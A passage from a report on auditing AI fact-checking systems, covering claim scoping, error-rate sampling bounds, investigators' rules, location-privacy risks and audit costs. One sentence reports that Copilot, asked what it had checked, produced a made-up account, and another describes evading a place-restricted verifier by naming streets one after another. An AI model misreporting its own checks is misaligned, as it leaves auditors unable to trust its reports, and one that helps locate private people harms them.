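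A single verdict of "mostly true" would have hidden that the weakest claims are about who died. The auditor should also decide beforehand whether an overly precise figure counts as an error. Otherwise they could choose the rule after seeing the results, to make the system look better or worse.

An auditor who checks claims separately can miss a misleading combination. An answer might include two true statements, that the coalition described its target as a gathering of fighters and that a witness saw about ten fighters at the market. Together they suggest that the witness confirmed the coalition's account, but ten fighters in a crowded market would not confirm it. Kekatos and colleagues report mixed results from splitting claims and found no formal test of whether a split preserves the original meaning. After grading the parts, the auditor should reread the whole answer and ask what a reader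 would conclude from it.

### A claim without a place or picture

Now suppose the assistant adds, "AI writes more than half of the Community Notes on X." The auditor's main task is to scope the claim by deciding what counts as a note and choosing a period, since there is no building to match or shadow to measure.

| Notes counted | Period | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed notes | September 2025 to March 2026 | 7.4% |
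| Notes rated helpful | September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9% |
| All proposed notes | 2–29 June 2026 | At least 41% |
| Notes rated helpful | 2–29 June 2026 | At least 52% |
| Notes rated helpful | September 2026 | At least 55% |

The figures up to March come from R Street Institute, those for June from Miller and colleagues, and the last from DiResta. The later figures are minimums because they cover only X's own accounts. If those accounts wrote about 90% of AI notes in June, as they did in September, AI's share of proposed notes in June was about 46% (41% / 0.9). The assistant's claim is true of notes rated helpful since June, but probably false of notes proposed in June.

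The auditor can fill in the same fields as before. The source is X's data on Community Notes, the place is the whole platform, and the time is the period in the table. Later ratings can change a note's status, so the auditor also records the date the status was read. Three groups did their own calculations, which guards against arithmetic mistakes, but all of them rely on X's data. The auditor should therefore state that the claim has no independent support outside the company.

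A version with a stated scope would be less memorable, but someone else could check it: "AI accounts wrote at least 52% of the notes proposed on X from 2 to 29 June 2026 and rated helpful by 30 June."

### How many claims to sample

No auditor can check every answer a popular system gives, so they have to draw a random sample. If the share of wrong claims is p, the chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

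(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a sample of 100 claims contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher rate, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound rises quickly if the sample contains errors.

| Errors found in 100 claims | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
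| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% |

The auditor needs 300 claims without an error to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. VeriFin's result of no false acceptances in 600 gives a bound of 0.5%, if future false claims resemble the ones in the test.

Even a low error rate per claim can affect many answers. If 3% of claims are wrong and each answer contains five, about 14% of answers will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent.

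Claims from the same answer often share a mistake. ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow fire was wrong about the source, the date and the street, perhaps because it had the wrong video. The formula for effective votes on a panel of models also applies here. Suppose an auditor takes five claims from each of 20 answers, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2. The 100 claims then provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 56, independent claims. If the auditor finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.4% instead of 3%. The auditor would do better to take one claim from each of 100 answers.

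Asking the same question again adds even less variety. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, or about 1,540 answers per model if they missed none. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Daily repetition is a good way to find inconsistent answers. But even if the 22 questions had been a random sample and a chatbot had answered them all correctly every day, its error rate on new questions could still be about 13%.

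The choice of claims also determines what an audit measures. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online and found that the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. This rate measures how often chatbots repeat known falsehoods, and is weak evidence of how often their everyday answers are wrong. Because the test used only ten claims, a chatbot that repeated none of them might still repeat up to 26% of similar ones.

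Auditors also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of them and find none in a sample of 100 claims, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 / (0.8 × 100), or about 3.8%. A second auditor who checks some of the same claims can help estimate how many errors the first one misses.

### Which rules carry over

Most of the investigators' rules work for AI answers, but some need changing and a few don't apply.

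| Rule | For AI answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each claim to its earliest known source | Keep | The evidence for a claim doesn't depend on who repeats it |
| Log searches and save pages | Keep | Software can do this automatically |
| State what is missing | Keep | A fluent answer can hide gaps |
| Correct errors openly | Keep | Old verdicts mislead new readers |
| Assess the source's credibility | Change | A model has witnessed nothing |
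| Look for corroboration | Change | Different models and pages may share an origin |
| Match buildings, terrain and shadows | Drop for abstract claims | A statistic has no physical scene |
| Have the investigator testify | Drop for the model | A model can't reliably recall how it did an earlier check |

Tracing matters even when a number is right, since AI agents often attach a real number to the wrong thing. Open correction is harder for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because a newspaper can amend the article everyone reads, while a chatbot's wrong answer may remain in thousands of private conversations. A user who asked Grok about Mamdani before Full Fact's article appeared wouldn't have learned that the answer later changed. An operator could notify people who received a withdrawn answer, but only if it kept a record of who they were.

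The auditor should judge a model's credibility by the documents it cites, its measured error rate on similar claims, and the interests of the company that runs it, not by its confident tone. The company's interests would matter, for example, to someone auditing notes about X, because X owns the main note-writing accounts.

To corroborate a claim, the auditor should count its separate origins rather than the pages or models that repeat it. Comparing two models' answers can still help the auditor find disagreements to investigate.

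When there is no physical scene to examine, an auditor has to rely on definitions and original records. For a statistic, these include the dataset and the method behind it, and for a claim about the law, the text in force on the date in question. Claims about causes or motives are harder to check because there may be no record that settles them. The answer should then include who holds each view and on what evidence.

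Lawyers can question a human expert about what they checked. If someone asks a model what it checked, it may produce a made-up answer, as Copilot did in the Tow Center's test. The person who operated or audited the system can testify from the log instead. That person can explain what the program did, but usually not why the model used one passage rather than another.

### Verifiers that can locate private photos

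A verifier that can identify where a war video was filmed can also find somebody's home from a photograph. Palmieri and colleagues list attacks on location privacy among the risks of AI systems for open-source investigation. They found that the studies proposing these systems did not test them for the misuse each capability makes possible.

Under the Berkeley Protocol's principle of data minimisation, investigators should collect and process information only if it is necessary for a stated purpose and proportionate to it. A verifier can refute a post's claim that a video shows Tel Aviv by establishing that the street is in Glasgow. The verifier doesn't need to identify the window from which someone filmed. In a war, publishing the exact camera position could endanger the person who lives there.

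Operators could try to prevent abuse by having the verifier check only places the user names. Someone could get around this by naming one street after another until the verifier confirms one, so the operator would also have to limit repeated questions about the same picture and make the verifier answer only as precisely as the claim requires. The verifier could also refuse to locate pictures of private people when no public claim is at stake, though it would sometimes misjudge which pictures those are.

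Data minimisation conflicts with keeping a full record. The log an auditor needs may contain a private photograph, its location and the name of the person who asked. The operator can store these separately, restrict who sees them and delete them after a fixed period, while keeping the photograph's hash and the verdict. After the deletion, auditors could still use the hash to confirm that a photograph someone gives them is the one the system received, but they couldn't check the location without the photograph.

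Where the system runs also matters, because a human rights group that sends a witness's video to a commercial model over the internet is sharing it with the provider. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that sensitive material may require a model that runs on the group's own computers. Such a model may be less accurate, so the group has to weigh the risk of getting a location wrong against the risk of exposing the witness.

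### Verdicts or evidence only

*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gives only indirect support to some people's view that AI systems should show where a claim or picture came from and leave the verdict to the reader. It reports a survey of 21 experts, mostly from Europe, on ways to counter AI-generated disinformation. The experts favoured provenance standards and rated detection tools the least effective of five strategies, at about 3.4 out of 7. The support is indirect because a detector that labels an image "fake" is different from a verifier that cites a map and a dated source.

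The lack of measured error rates is a stronger reason for caution. In the 74 studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, only one system built for open-source intelligence had its rate of invented content measured from start to finish. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others couldn't reproduce. Verdict labels are also hard to compare, because fact-checking organisations use different scales and Kekatos and colleagues found no agreed way to convert between them.

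*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers an automatic check, a chatbot, a table of the data and a chart builder, but leaves the verdict to the user. Twenty-two people used it to check statistics in an article. Some started with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some did the reverse, and some used both together. They trusted the AI more when several tools agreed. That trust may have been partly misplaced, because the tools shared one dataset, so their agreement couldn't show that the data were right.

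The argument for verdicts is that many readers want an answer and won't examine the evidence. Provenance alone can also mislead them, because a photograph with a reliable record of its origin may still carry a false caption. A list of sources isn't neutral either, since the system chose which ones to show.

Community Notes are a compromise, because they give context and a source instead of a score. But X's system gives AI writers no way to submit a note saying that a post is accurate. If an AI writer adds no note to a post, readers can't tell whether it checked the post and found it accurate, couldn't check it, or never saw it.

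A sensible rule would be to always show the evidence, but give a verdict only on kinds of claim for which someone has measured the system's false-acceptance rate. The system might then give a verdict on a company's reported revenue, but only list the evidence about who fired a missile. Some answers would be less satisfying, but readers would know that the system had been tested on the kind of claim it was judging.

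### The cost of a full audit

The investigators' full procedure is too expensive for routine use, as the Yemen hackathon showed. Lighter checks might cost about $100 to $600 per claim. That range comes from R Street Institute's estimate that AI notes had potentially saved between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional fact-checking labour, divided by the roughly 5,700 AI notes that X displayed. At that price, checking 300 claims would cost $30,000 to $180,000. A large AI company could afford that once or twice a year, but most charities could not. The true cost would vary a lot, because confirming a chief executive's name takes minutes and locating a video can take days.

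Software can do some checks on every answer, such as whether each link works and whether the cited page contains the number. X requires working links in at least 95% of a new AI writer's recent notes before it lets the writer publish. Checking links catches invented addresses, but not real pages that don't support the claim. People can then check a random sample and reserve the full procedure for claims that could send someone to prison or start a panic.

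Auditors will also want to look at answers the software flags as suspicious. They should report these separately from the random sample, because flagged answers probably contain more errors than the rest, and combining the two would make the system look worse than it is.

Outside auditors also need access to the version of a model that the public uses. Full Fact accessed the models through developer channels, and both Google and OpenAI replied that this wasn't what ordinary users see. The companies could address this objection by giving independent auditors the consumer version, its exact model number and its search logs.
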